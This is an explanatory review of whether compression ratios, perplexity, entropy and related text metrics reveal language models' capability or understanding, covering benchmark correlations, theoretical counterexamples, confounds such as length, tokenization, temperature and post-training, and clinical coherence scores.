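*Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) offers a more deflationary explanation. It measures how surprising a benchmark's words are using only each word's frequency in the pretraining data, ignoring word order. In controlled pretraining experiments, benchmark scores were higher when the words were less surprising by this measure. Word frequencies involve no understanding, so part of what benchmarks measure must correlate with familiar vocabulary. But these experiments compared training corpora, whereas Huang and colleagues compared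 finished models, so the results don't establish how much of the −0.95 correlation familiarity could explain.

Exceptions also occur at small scale. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) describes several GPT-2-style models trained by a programmer. Some had a lower loss on test text than OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 but did worse on an instruction-following test after fine-tuning. The most plausible explanation seemed to be that OpenAI had used much more training data than was optimal for a model of that size. If so, two models with about the same loss can differ in how well they respond to later training.

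### OpenAI's loss curve

The case for perplexity as a measure of capability became more prominent in November 2026, when Pachocki published the log-perplexities of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining only). Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the token that actually came next, so GPT-4 and the mathematically capable model differ by only seven percentage points.

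In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. They did the analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All the models were scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of their training data. Two straight lines fitted to the data show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

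The curve roughly matches what people have seen the models do. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, and finds it fascinating that the measure still correlates so well with perceived real-world performance.

Some objections concern the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text. The post describes an artifact as possible but unlikely.

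Others accept the numbers but dispute the interpretation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This would produce the same bend in early 2026 without a change in the underlying pace of research. Which explanation is right matters little for the question of understanding, which depends on whether the models' abilities show the same bend.

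### Capability gains that the loss misses

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a research note of December 5, 2026, in which METR staff compared OpenAI's perplexity curve with two indices that combine results from many benchmarks. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own index shows a break in early 2026. The researchers tentatively suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output, such as long written reasoning before an answer. The benchmarks let models write as much of this as they need, so a model can improve greatly on them while its loss hardly changes.

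Most of that skill comes from a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models, with a capability index called AECI.

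| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The correlation between loss and index across these four models is 0.08, which is practically zero. Kaplan picked the models to make the point, and four is a tiny sample. Still, GPT-4o and o1 differ by 15.5 points at the same loss, and GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss but ranks third. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's curve, where pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the two models clearly differ in capability.

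Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress is not reflected in the loss. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each one's base model, corrected it for tokenizer differences, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the ECI score from this number and the release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed perplexity, the score rises by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models of the period, so about half of the progress happened at constant perplexity.

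This study also answers one objection to OpenAI's curve, that recent models do better on its code test because they train on more code. Ivanov used web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended, and the type of text made little difference. The 90% figure comes from perplexity and date combined, so it is not directly comparable with the figure from Huang and colleagues, who used only the compression score. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

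Huang and colleagues found a cleaner relation in 2024 because they concentrated on base models, whose abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. As developers put more effort into the later stages of training, loss on outside text came to measure only one of the contributors to a model's abilities.

### From outside text to a model's own output

The correlations support comparing two models by how well they compress a text, provided that neither has seen it and both have had similar post-training. The model that encodes the text in fewer bits per character is probably more capable, and it probably also does better on new questions, which is a large part of understanding under the working definition.

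These correlations don't support inferring a model's understanding from the compressibility of what it writes. The studies held the text fixed and varied the model, whereas computing gzip ratios on a chatbot's answers varies the text. If the correlation carried over to a model's own output, a model stuck repeating one sentence would seem to have great understanding, because gzip shrinks its text to almost nothing and the model itself predicts that text almost perfectly.

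The relation can even reverse in ordinary writing. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Holtzman and colleagues that beam search produced worse text than nucleus sampling, even though its text was more probable according to the model. Beam search looks for a continuation that is highly probable as a whole, while nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens.

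A correlation across 30 models doesn't show which of two answers by the same model rests on better understanding. Within one model, surprisal depends heavily on subject, wording, length and tokenization. A stock phrase about quantum mechanics will have a lower perplexity than an unusual but correct explanation of it. Ranking answers requires a correlation computed across answers, with an independent measure of understanding for each. Some researchers compute compression on the model's activations instead of the text, but this measures a different object and needs its own validation.

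### Wrong copies with a low perplexity

Veličković and colleagues prove that perplexity can be misleading even for a single model on a single, well-defined task. The model reads a string of bits followed by a stop symbol, such as 01010|, and has to copy the bits. The copy is correct only if every bit is right.

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, with what are called compact position embeddings. This means that the numbers by which the model keeps track of word order stay within bounds, which is true of most methods in common use. The model also has to decode greedily. Finally, there has to be an infinite string α whose every beginning, however long, the model copies correctly, with a probability of at least 1 − γ on each correct bit, where γ is below 1/2. Then for any margin ε, however small, and any sufficiently large length N, there is a string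 β of length N that the model copies wrongly and for which

log-perplexity(β) < −ln(1 − γ) + ε

If the model copies α with complete certainty, γ is zero and the log-perplexity of the wrong copies approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof takes the first N bits of α and flips one of them to get β. A 2025 theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that a transformer of this kind is continuous in its input, meaning that if two inputs of the same length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, their output probabilities are nearly equal. When N is large enough, one flipped bit is a small enough fraction, so the model responds to β almost exactly as it does to α, outputs α, and gets the flipped bit wrong. That bit has a high surprisal, but log-perplexity averages surprisal over all N bits, so a single bit barely changes it. The proof assumes that the software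 never produces a probability of exactly zero, which keeps the surprisal finite.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.999 to every bit of α, whether the input is α or β. At the flipped position, the correct bit of β then gets a probability of 0.001, which is a surprisal of 6.9 nats.

| Length | Log-perplexity of the correct copy | Log-perplexity of the wrong copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.69 |
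| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0079 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 |

At 10 bits the error is obvious from the perplexity, and at 10,000 it has almost disappeared. There is still exactly one wrong bit.

The theorem guarantees that such a length exists for every model that meets the conditions. But finding it for a particular model would require knowing how quickly the model's outputs change with its input, and the length could exceed that of any input the model will ever read. The assumption of infinitely many correct beginnings is also strong, and no experiment can verify it. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of the model producing anything other than α when given β is at most N(γ + ε). This bound is informative only if the model is extremely confident relative to the length of the string.

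Veličković and colleagues therefore tested whether the effect appears at practical lengths. They used a small transformer trained only to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and they also prompted Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model with about four billion parameters, to copy strings. The string α was all zeros, and β was the same except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the output probabilities for the two became more alike. The probability of the correct bits stayed high for α at most lengths but collapsed for β, while the two log-perplexities moved closer together.

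The Gemma results are noisy. The model has a large vocabulary and sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early, partly because it miscounts the zeros. Veličković and colleagues drew trend lines through the data and argue that the overall pattern holds. A string of identical digits is also close to the hardest case for counting. The test supports the mechanism in one small model but doesn't show how well the current leading models copy.

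Researchers have long complained that perplexity averages over all the tokens in a long document. Fang and colleagues argued in 2025 that averaging over thousands of tokens loses the useful signal, and proposed LongPPL, a version that averages over far fewer. Veličković and colleagues agree that this would avoid much of the smoothing. It would not help with the second problem they raise, which arises even with a single token.

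### Accuracy and confidence

Consider a model that answers questions with two options and always gives its chosen option the same probability, 1 − γ. If a is the share of questions it gets right, then

log-perplexity = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

The first term is the small penalty for not being completely certain of the right answers, and the second the much larger one for having given only γ to the right answer when the model was wrong. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 and a confidence of 0.99 scores

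−0.80 ln 0.99 − 0.20 ln 0.01 = 0.008 + 0.921 = 0.93

and a model with an accuracy of 0.70 and a confidence of 0.70 scores

−0.70 ln 0.70 − 0.30 ln 0.30 = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.61

Lower perplexity is better, so the model that is ten percentage points less accurate ranks higher. The first model would need an accuracy of about 0.87 to match the second model's perplexity while keeping its confidence at 0.99.

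Perplexity can also favor a less accurate model. A model that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of only 0.60 scores 0.551, while one that is right 77% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 gets a better (lower) score of 0.542. Veličković and colleagues call this kind of gain an "unjustified free lunch", since an accurate but hesitant model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident, even if it also becomes less accurate.

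Perplexity's penalty for overconfidence is defensible, since anyone who bets on the probabilities of a forecaster who announces 99% and is right 80% of the time will lose money. For a given accuracy, log-perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. With a confidence of 0.80, the 80% model would have scored 0.50 and won. But log-perplexity measures accuracy and calibration together, so someone who looks only at the total can't tell which of them is responsible.

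The extra penalty also need not reflect what goes on in the network, because changing the temperature alone can remove it, as it changed the entropy in the earlier example. Dividing the 80% model's logits by 3.3 lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.80 and its log-perplexity from 0.93 to 0.50, without changing any of its greedy answers.

Ivanov gives a more extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable the model is.

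Real models don't have one fixed confidence, so Veličković and colleagues also tested how often perplexity picks the wrong model in practice. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to compute parity, the same function as the four-unit network in the previous section. They saved a copy every 100 steps over 5,000 steps of training, then scored all the copies on new strings. On strings of the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, almost the same as in the study by Huang and colleagues. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The copy with the highest accuracy on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities and one of the lowest entropies. It was usually confident, so its wrong answers greatly increased its perplexity.

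The reversal may be unusually strong here because parity is an artificial task and notoriously hard for transformers to extend to longer inputs. But most accounts distinguish understanding from memorization by the ability to handle unfamiliar cases, and the correlation did not hold for those cases.

### Good prediction with an incoherent map

A model may predict accurately and with suitable confidence while representing its subject poorly. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn, and they found valid routes between most pairs of intersections. On an ordinary test of next-token prediction, they would have appeared to have learned the street map.

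Vafa and colleagues checked this using the constraints that a map imposes across routes. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible after both. If they end at different intersections, some continuation should be legal after one but not the other. The models often violated these constraints. A street map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. When the researchers replaced about 1% of the turns proposed by a model trained on shortest routes with other legal turns, its share of successful trips fell from nearly all to roughly two thirds.

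A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to physics. A transformer trained on simulated solar systems learned to predict the planets' orbits very accurately. The experimenters then fine-tuned it to predict the forces acting on the planets, and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Instead of Newton's law, which is the same for every solar system, they found formulas that made no physical sense and that changed with the sample of systems. The model had apparently learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits without learning the law behind them.

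The usual reply is that such failures may shrink with scale. Both transformers were small, and each trained on only one kind of data. In the taxi study, a model trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better than models trained on efficient routes, probably because random walks cover more unusual situations. Large models train on far more varied text, in which an inaccurate picture of the world raises surprisal more often. A model that produces new results in mathematics is also hard to explain as a collection of rules of thumb, and according to Pachocki, such results began at a particular level of loss.

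The reply is plausible, and the Vafa studies should not count as evidence about the limits of current models. But a lower loss does not by itself show that the internal map has become coherent. Efficient routes rarely include detours, so a model can get every detour wrong with little effect on its average loss. To find out whether a larger model has a better map, researchers have to test it on forced detours or examine its activations.

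## Measurements of text: what else changes the scores

Few researchers can examine a commercial chatbot's activations, but anyone can compress its answers with gzip. The resulting score depends on the answer's length, genre, language and repetitiveness, as well as how the operator sampled it and how the developer trained the model. Scores that use probabilities also depend on which model computes them. A difference in scores between two texts is evidence of a difference in understanding or honesty only if the researcher has ruled out these other explanations.

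### Length

Gzip works by replacing strings that repeat earlier ones, so it compresses the opening sentences of a text very little. The file format also adds at least 18 bytes to every file. Those 18 bytes raise the compression ratio of a 60-byte sentence by 0.30 and that of a 3,000-byte essay by 0.006. Perplexity has a similar problem, since the scoring model must predict the first tokens with almost no context.

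*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* shows how much length matters when comparing human and model text. Its main corpus contains human passages, each with a human continuation and continuations by six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3.1. The human continuations clustered around 479 words, while the models' varied much more in length. The researchers therefore compared 1,000 human texts with 1,000 model texts, all between 466 and 489 words, the middle half of the human lengths.

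The model texts had a lower median compression ratio, so they were more regular, and a minority were far more regular than the rest. But the two groups had similar word entropy, which depends only on how often each word occurs. The extra regularity is probably in how the models arranged their words, such as in recurring phrases and sentence patterns.

The researchers also computed the ratio for the first sentence of each text, then for the first two, and so on. After about 20 sentences, the human ratio leveled off while the models' ratio kept falling. A model's ratio can therefore resemble a human writer's in a paragraph but differ from it in an essay.

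Reference lists of 479 words drawn at random from the corpus vocabulary compressed worse than both the human and the model texts. Lists in which every word was equally likely compressed worse than those that followed natural word frequencies. Poor compressibility is not a reliable sign of complex thought, because choosing words at random also produces it.

### Topic and genre

The same researchers compared 9,279 Wikipedia pages with their counterparts in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia in which a language model rewrites and expands Wikipedia's content. Grokipedia was again more compressible, but the gap became clear only at around 50 sentences and narrowed again toward 500, probably because the model mostly rewrites the beginning of a page, so longer extracts contain more human text. Word entropy, which had been similar in the first corpus, was higher in Grokipedia. The machine text therefore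 had a more varied vocabulary but was still easier to compress.

On social media the difference reversed. The researchers compared 20,000 posts from Moltbook, a platform where AI agents write all the posts, with 20,000 Reddit posts from before 2018. At shorter lengths, the agents' posts were slightly less compressible than the human ones, and the gap narrowed after about 25 sentences. The researchers suggest that short posts leave little room for long-range regularities to build up, and that prompts asking for casual conversation may also change the style.

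The reversal on Moltbook fits with what *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* found earlier, that machine text can be less compressible than human text. Classifiers can still use such features to identify which model wrote a text, but they have to be trained separately for each genre. No single cut-off on the gzip ratio reliably separates human from machine text across genres, and inferring a model's internal properties is harder than telling the two apart.

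### Language and tokenization

Compression ratios depend on byte counts, which differ between languages. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) explains that UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, stores an English letter in one byte, an Arabic letter in two and a Chinese character in three. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, what a reader sees as one unit may be a consonant and several marks, each stored in three bytes.

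The same text can have different compression ratios in different character encodings. Suppose a Chinese text of 1,000 characters takes 3,000 bytes in UTF-8 and gzip reduces it to 1,500, a ratio of 0.50. In UTF-16, which uses two bytes for each of these characters, the text takes 2,000 bytes. If the compressed file is still about 1,500 bytes, the ratio is about 0.75.

Tokenization has a similar effect on perplexity. Suppose two models give a word a probability of 1/64, which is a surprisal of 6 bits. One model has a single token for the word, so its perplexity is 64. The other splits the word into three tokens with 2 bits each, so its perplexity is 4. The two models predict the word equally well, and dividing the surprisal by the number of characters would give them the same score.

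Such artifacts have been mistaken for properties of languages. Shani and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which language models did worse on languages with many inflected word forms. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms, and later studies that controlled for tokenization and the amount of training data found that inflection mattered much less than people had thought.

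The script a text is written in can change its score, even when the language and wording stay the same. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, scored ten Japanese novels in the normal mixture of Chinese characters and phonetic signs, and again in phonetic signs alone. A standard repetition score, which measures how many pairs of neighboring tokens have occurred before, rose from 0.60 to 0.78, with an average relative difference of 29.8%.

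### Sampling temperature

Lowering the temperature reduces the entropy at a given step without changing the activations, as in the earlier four-word example. The effect is larger than in that example when there are three possible next tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. At 0.5, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy is 0.44 nats, about half.

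Later steps do differ, because the program adds each sampled token to the text the network uses to predict the next one. If every step had the same three logits, the probability of sampling the most likely token ten times in a row would be 24% at the lower temperature and 1.7% at the higher one. Once two runs sample different tokens, the network processes different texts, and its activations differ too.

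Texts sampled at different temperatures therefore come with different activations, but the operator's setting is the original cause of the changes in both activations and score. To remove this influence, an experimenter can give the model a fixed text to read and compute the entropy from the logits before they are divided by the temperature. A researcher who has only a chatbot's published answers can't do this and often doesn't know the temperature.

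### Post-training

Training after pretraining also changes a model's entropy permanently. One kind, instruction tuning, trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. They computed the entropy over the answer options and divided it by its maximum, so that 0 means complete certainty and 1 means no preference. Instruction tuning lowered this entropy in all nine comparisons, while accuracy rose in some, hardly changed in others and fell in one. The table shows four of the comparisons.

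| Model and test | Entropy before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic knowledge | 0.430 → 0.131 | 71.8% → 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B, academic knowledge | 0.680 → 0.328 | 59.6% → 59.7% |
| Mistral-7B, common sense | 0.736 → 0.268 | 57.4% → 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense | 0.268 → 0.076 | 85.2% → 82.5% |

In the first row, the entropy fell by more than two thirds, although the model had gained no knowledge. It had become overconfident, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy grew from 4.4 to 21.3 percentage points.

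Proskurina and colleagues also had the models write five justifications for each answer and measured their variety. After tuning, the five justifications became more similar to one another in every case. But the share of distinct word pairs, another common measure of variety, rose for Mistral and Llama on the common-sense test, even when the researchers compared only texts of equal length that defended the same answer. In the corpus of human and model continuations, instruction tuning moved Llama's scores closer to the human scores, but a gap remained.

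More certainty doesn't guarantee better code either. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that instruction tuning can make a model more certain of programs that fail their tests.

Reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards successful attempts, usually lowers entropy too. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. On average across the models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

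Consider the three logits from the temperature example. If the most probable token led to a success, training might raise its logit from 2 to 3, which would lower the entropy from 0.83 to 0.52 nats. If the least probable token led to the success instead, and training raised its logit from 0 to 1, the entropy would rise to 0.98 nats. Cui and colleagues derive a general rule: entropy falls when the tokens whose logits rise are mostly those that were already probable. This held for most of the training, since a capable model's successes usually come from tokens that were already probable.

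Their results also contain the best argument for entropy as an indicator. During a training run, performance R and entropy H closely followed the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the run. With a curve fitted to only the first 36 steps, they predicted the performance of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Someone who watches one model train under known conditions can therefore learn a lot from its entropy.

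But the constants depend on the model and the training data, so models with the same entropy can perform differently. The relation also stopped holding when Cui and colleagues limited the updates from the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy. The models kept more entropy and ended up better at mathematics. The researchers doubt that the curve is universal, because other groups with different models or training data saw other patterns.

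*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that entropy depends partly on the limit on the size of each update, the reuse of attempts from an earlier version of the model, and the diversity of the training problems. It also finds that models whose entropy collapses further are worse calibrated. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as the agent stopped exploring alternatives. A reader who saw only the agent's output might have mistaken the drop for growing knowledge.

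### Neurons that adjust confidence

Some models contain a mechanism that works much like temperature. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied what earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. A neuron here is a single unit that adds a varying multiple of a fixed vector to the activations. Before the matrix W turns the final activation vector into logits, a normalization step rescales the vector to a standard length. Entropy neurons lengthen the vector in directions that have almost no effect on the logits, so the rescaling shrinks the components that do affect them.

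Suppose the final vector is (12, 9) and W uses only the first number. The vector has length 15, so rescaling it to length 1 changes the first number to 12/15 = 0.8. If an entropy neuron raises the second number from 9 to 16, the length becomes 20 and the first number is rescaled to 12/20 = 0.6 instead. Every logit therefore shrinks by a quarter. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.75 and 0. Their order stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.93 nats. Raising the temperature to 1.33 would have had the same effect.

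Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in GPT-2 and in several other models with up to seven billion parameters. In one experiment, they gave the smallest version of GPT-2 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model became very confident on the second copy. When the researchers capped one entropy neuron at its average level on the first copy, the entropy on the second fell by up to 70% more. The neuron normally lowers the model's confidence, which slightly raises surprisal when the prediction is right and avoids a very high surprisal when it is wrong.

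An active entropy neuron changes the model's activations, while the temperature setting does not. A rise in entropy can therefore have an internal cause and still reveal little about the model's knowledge, since the top-ranked token usually stays the same.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 that work without the normalization step. Disabling the top three entropy neurons in those versions changed almost nothing, as one would expect if the neurons act through normalization. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found largely the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, so these neurons can't explain why post-training changes confidence.

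Entropy neurons may influence the content of a model's answer as well as its entropy. When a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to rely on one or the other. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that removing the entropy neurons from Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, made it switch more often to the version in the prompt. The effect on which source the model used ranked in the top 1% when compared with the effects of removing 100 random sets of other neurons.

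### Repetition

A text that repeats itself is easy to predict and compress, whatever the reason for the repetition. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) observed this in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, which tested prompts, additional training and direct changes to the activations as ways to make models write about a chosen subject. One of the altered models was supposed to write about carrots but kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." An outside model gives such text a low perplexity. Original phrasing tends to raise perplexity, as in "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which a fine-tuned model wrote when it had to describe a sound and mention socks.

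The researchers compared perplexity with fluency ratings from a large judging model, whose ratings agreed substantially with human ratings on about 1,200 texts. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81.

Text-only metrics can measure properties of text very well, but the type-token ratio's success here is limited. It did well because the least fluent texts were the repetitive ones, and Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler faults. A random word list would score very high on it. Another score that takes little compute, the similarity between a text's sentence vector and that of the requested subject, correlated at 0.97 with the judge's rating of whether the text was about that subject.

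Du and Tanaka-Ishii found that bad text can have either a lower or a higher perplexity than normal text. They compared normal answers to 20 general questions with answers that GPT-4o had deliberately made bad. Under Falcon3-10B, the normal answers had an average perplexity of 10.79, compared with 1.25 for repetitive answers, 4.24 for bland ones and 13.24 for incoherent ones. A low perplexity therefore doesn't distinguish good text from dull text, and a text that is partly repetitive and partly incoherent could have an ordinary average.

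### Coherence scores and thought disorder

Repetition also raises the usual coherence score. This score averages the similarity between neighboring sentences, normally measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose three sentences have the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The first two have a similarity of 0.8 and the last two 0.6, so the text scores 0.7. A text made of three copies of the first sentence would score 1, the maximum. In the original text, the first and last sentences have a similarity of 0, so a text can drift without scoring low.

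Psychiatry has used such scores the longest to infer what goes on inside a speaker. People with psychotic disorders often show thought disorder, which clinicians recognize by disorganized or incoherent speech. According to *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis*, Elvevåg and colleagues were the first to propose measuring it with word vectors. Their method, latent semantic analysis, gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "desk" and "table". They used it to measure how coherent adjacent words were and, separately, how far a speaker strayed from the topic over time.

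Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015) had the best-known early success, in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*. They analyzed interviews with young people at high risk of psychosis to predict who would later develop it. Cecchi and Corcoran (2018), in *Automated Analysis of Recent-Onset and Prodromal Schizophrenia*, report 100% accuracy in the original group. The method combined coherence with the length of the longest phrase and the use of determiners (words such as "that" and "which"), according to *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Methods for Automatic Prediction of Schizophrenia*.

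Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018, *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth*) then tested the approach on other people by applying automated analysis to interviews that another group had collected and scored by hand. Cecchi and Corcoran asked whether their model could also distinguish 18 patients with recent-onset schizophrenia from 12 healthy people. Samples of this size leave a lot of uncertainty. If a method classifies 24 of 30 people correctly, its observed accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%.

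*Language abnormalities in schizophrenia*, a later review, reports good but no longer perfect results. In one study of people at high risk, those who later developed psychosis had lower and more variable coherence and used fewer possessive pronouns. These features predicted the outcome with 79% accuracy in the test data. In another study, measures of how words connect to one another distinguished patients from healthy people with 85% accuracy. The review describes the approach as promising for diagnosis, though with obstacles remaining. Language is probably one of them, because the word vectors come from a particular body of text, and a cut-off that works for English interviews may not work for Danish or Chinese ones.

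In these studies, clinicians established who had become psychotic without using the coherence score, so the researchers could check the score against the condition and find out how often it was wrong. Research on language models mostly lacks this kind of independent check. The speakers in these studies were also all human, and the healthy ones showed what normal speech looks like in the same kind of interview. There is no such reference for a chatbot's low coherence score, and a high sampling temperature is enough to lower the score.

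### The scoring model and correlation dimension

Researchers who can't get a closed chatbot's own probabilities often score its text with an open model. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that the scores can be misleading if the two models differ in knowledge, style or design.

The clearest measured case comes from Du and Tanaka-Ishii, who propose a new metric called correlation dimension. At every position in a text, the scoring model assigns a log-probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these numbers form a long vector. If the vectors at two positions are close together, the model expects much the same continuation at both. Let S(ε) be the share of all pairs of positions whose vectors are less than a distance ε apart. For small distances, S(ε) grows roughly in proportion to

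ε^d

and the exponent d is the correlation dimension. If d is 2, doubling the distance quadruples the number of close pairs. If d is 6.5, it multiplies the number by about 90. A low value means that the predictions keep returning to a few similar states, and a high value that they range more widely.

Du and Tanaka-Ishii ran several models on articles from a philosophy encyclopedia, and the better models converged on a value of about 6.5. For one article containing a long list of obscure scholars, seven models gave values from 3.14 to 8.49. All seven scored the same text, so the differences came entirely from the models.

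In this case the differences may be informative, because the scoring models were the object of study. Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked each model to complete the list of names. Falcon3-7B and Falcon3-10B recalled the right names and had the two highest values, 6.68 and 8.49. The other five invented names and had values between 3.14 and 4.42. These five included Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, so size alone doesn't explain the result. A possible explanation is that recalling a name depends on distant parts of the text, whereas inventing one requires only the format of the list.

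Other results also support correlation dimension as a metric. In the earlier experiment, it was lower for all three kinds of bad answer (3.80 for repetitive, 3.96 for incoherent and 4.51 for bland text) than for normal answers (5.04), whereas perplexity rose for some kinds and fell for others. When eight models continued a list of random names, the correlation dimension of their output had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their scores on a separate test of long-text writing. Changing the script of the Japanese novels shifted it by only 5.7%.

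But the other confounds still affect it. With the same scoring model, Falcon3-10B, normal answers to general questions scored 5.04 and philosophy articles 6.56, a larger difference than that between normal and bland answers. As the scoring model was allowed to see more of the text, the value rose from about 3 to about 8, then fell to 6.5. Incoherence can also raise or lower the value, and randomly shuffled text usually scores above 10.

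The evidence on invented names is also weak. It comes from one article, and if correlation dimension were unrelated to recall, there would still be a 1 in 21 chance that the two successful models had the two highest values. Both belong to the same model family, so something else in their training could account for the high values and the correct names. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also measured the dimension while the models were reading an existing article, so the result doesn't show that one can recognize a false answer from its text. The calculation needs the full set of logits at every position, which the developers of closed models usually don't release.

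## Attempts to measure integration in brains and language models

Doctors sometimes have to judge whether a patient who responds to nothing is conscious. One of the best-performing scores doesn't require the patient to say or do anything. It measures how much a recording of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse can be compressed, using the same kind of compression as gzip.

### The perturbational complexity index

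Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They based it on the idea behind integrated information theory (IIT) that a conscious brain must be both integrated (its areas affect one another) and differentiated (they don't all do the same thing).

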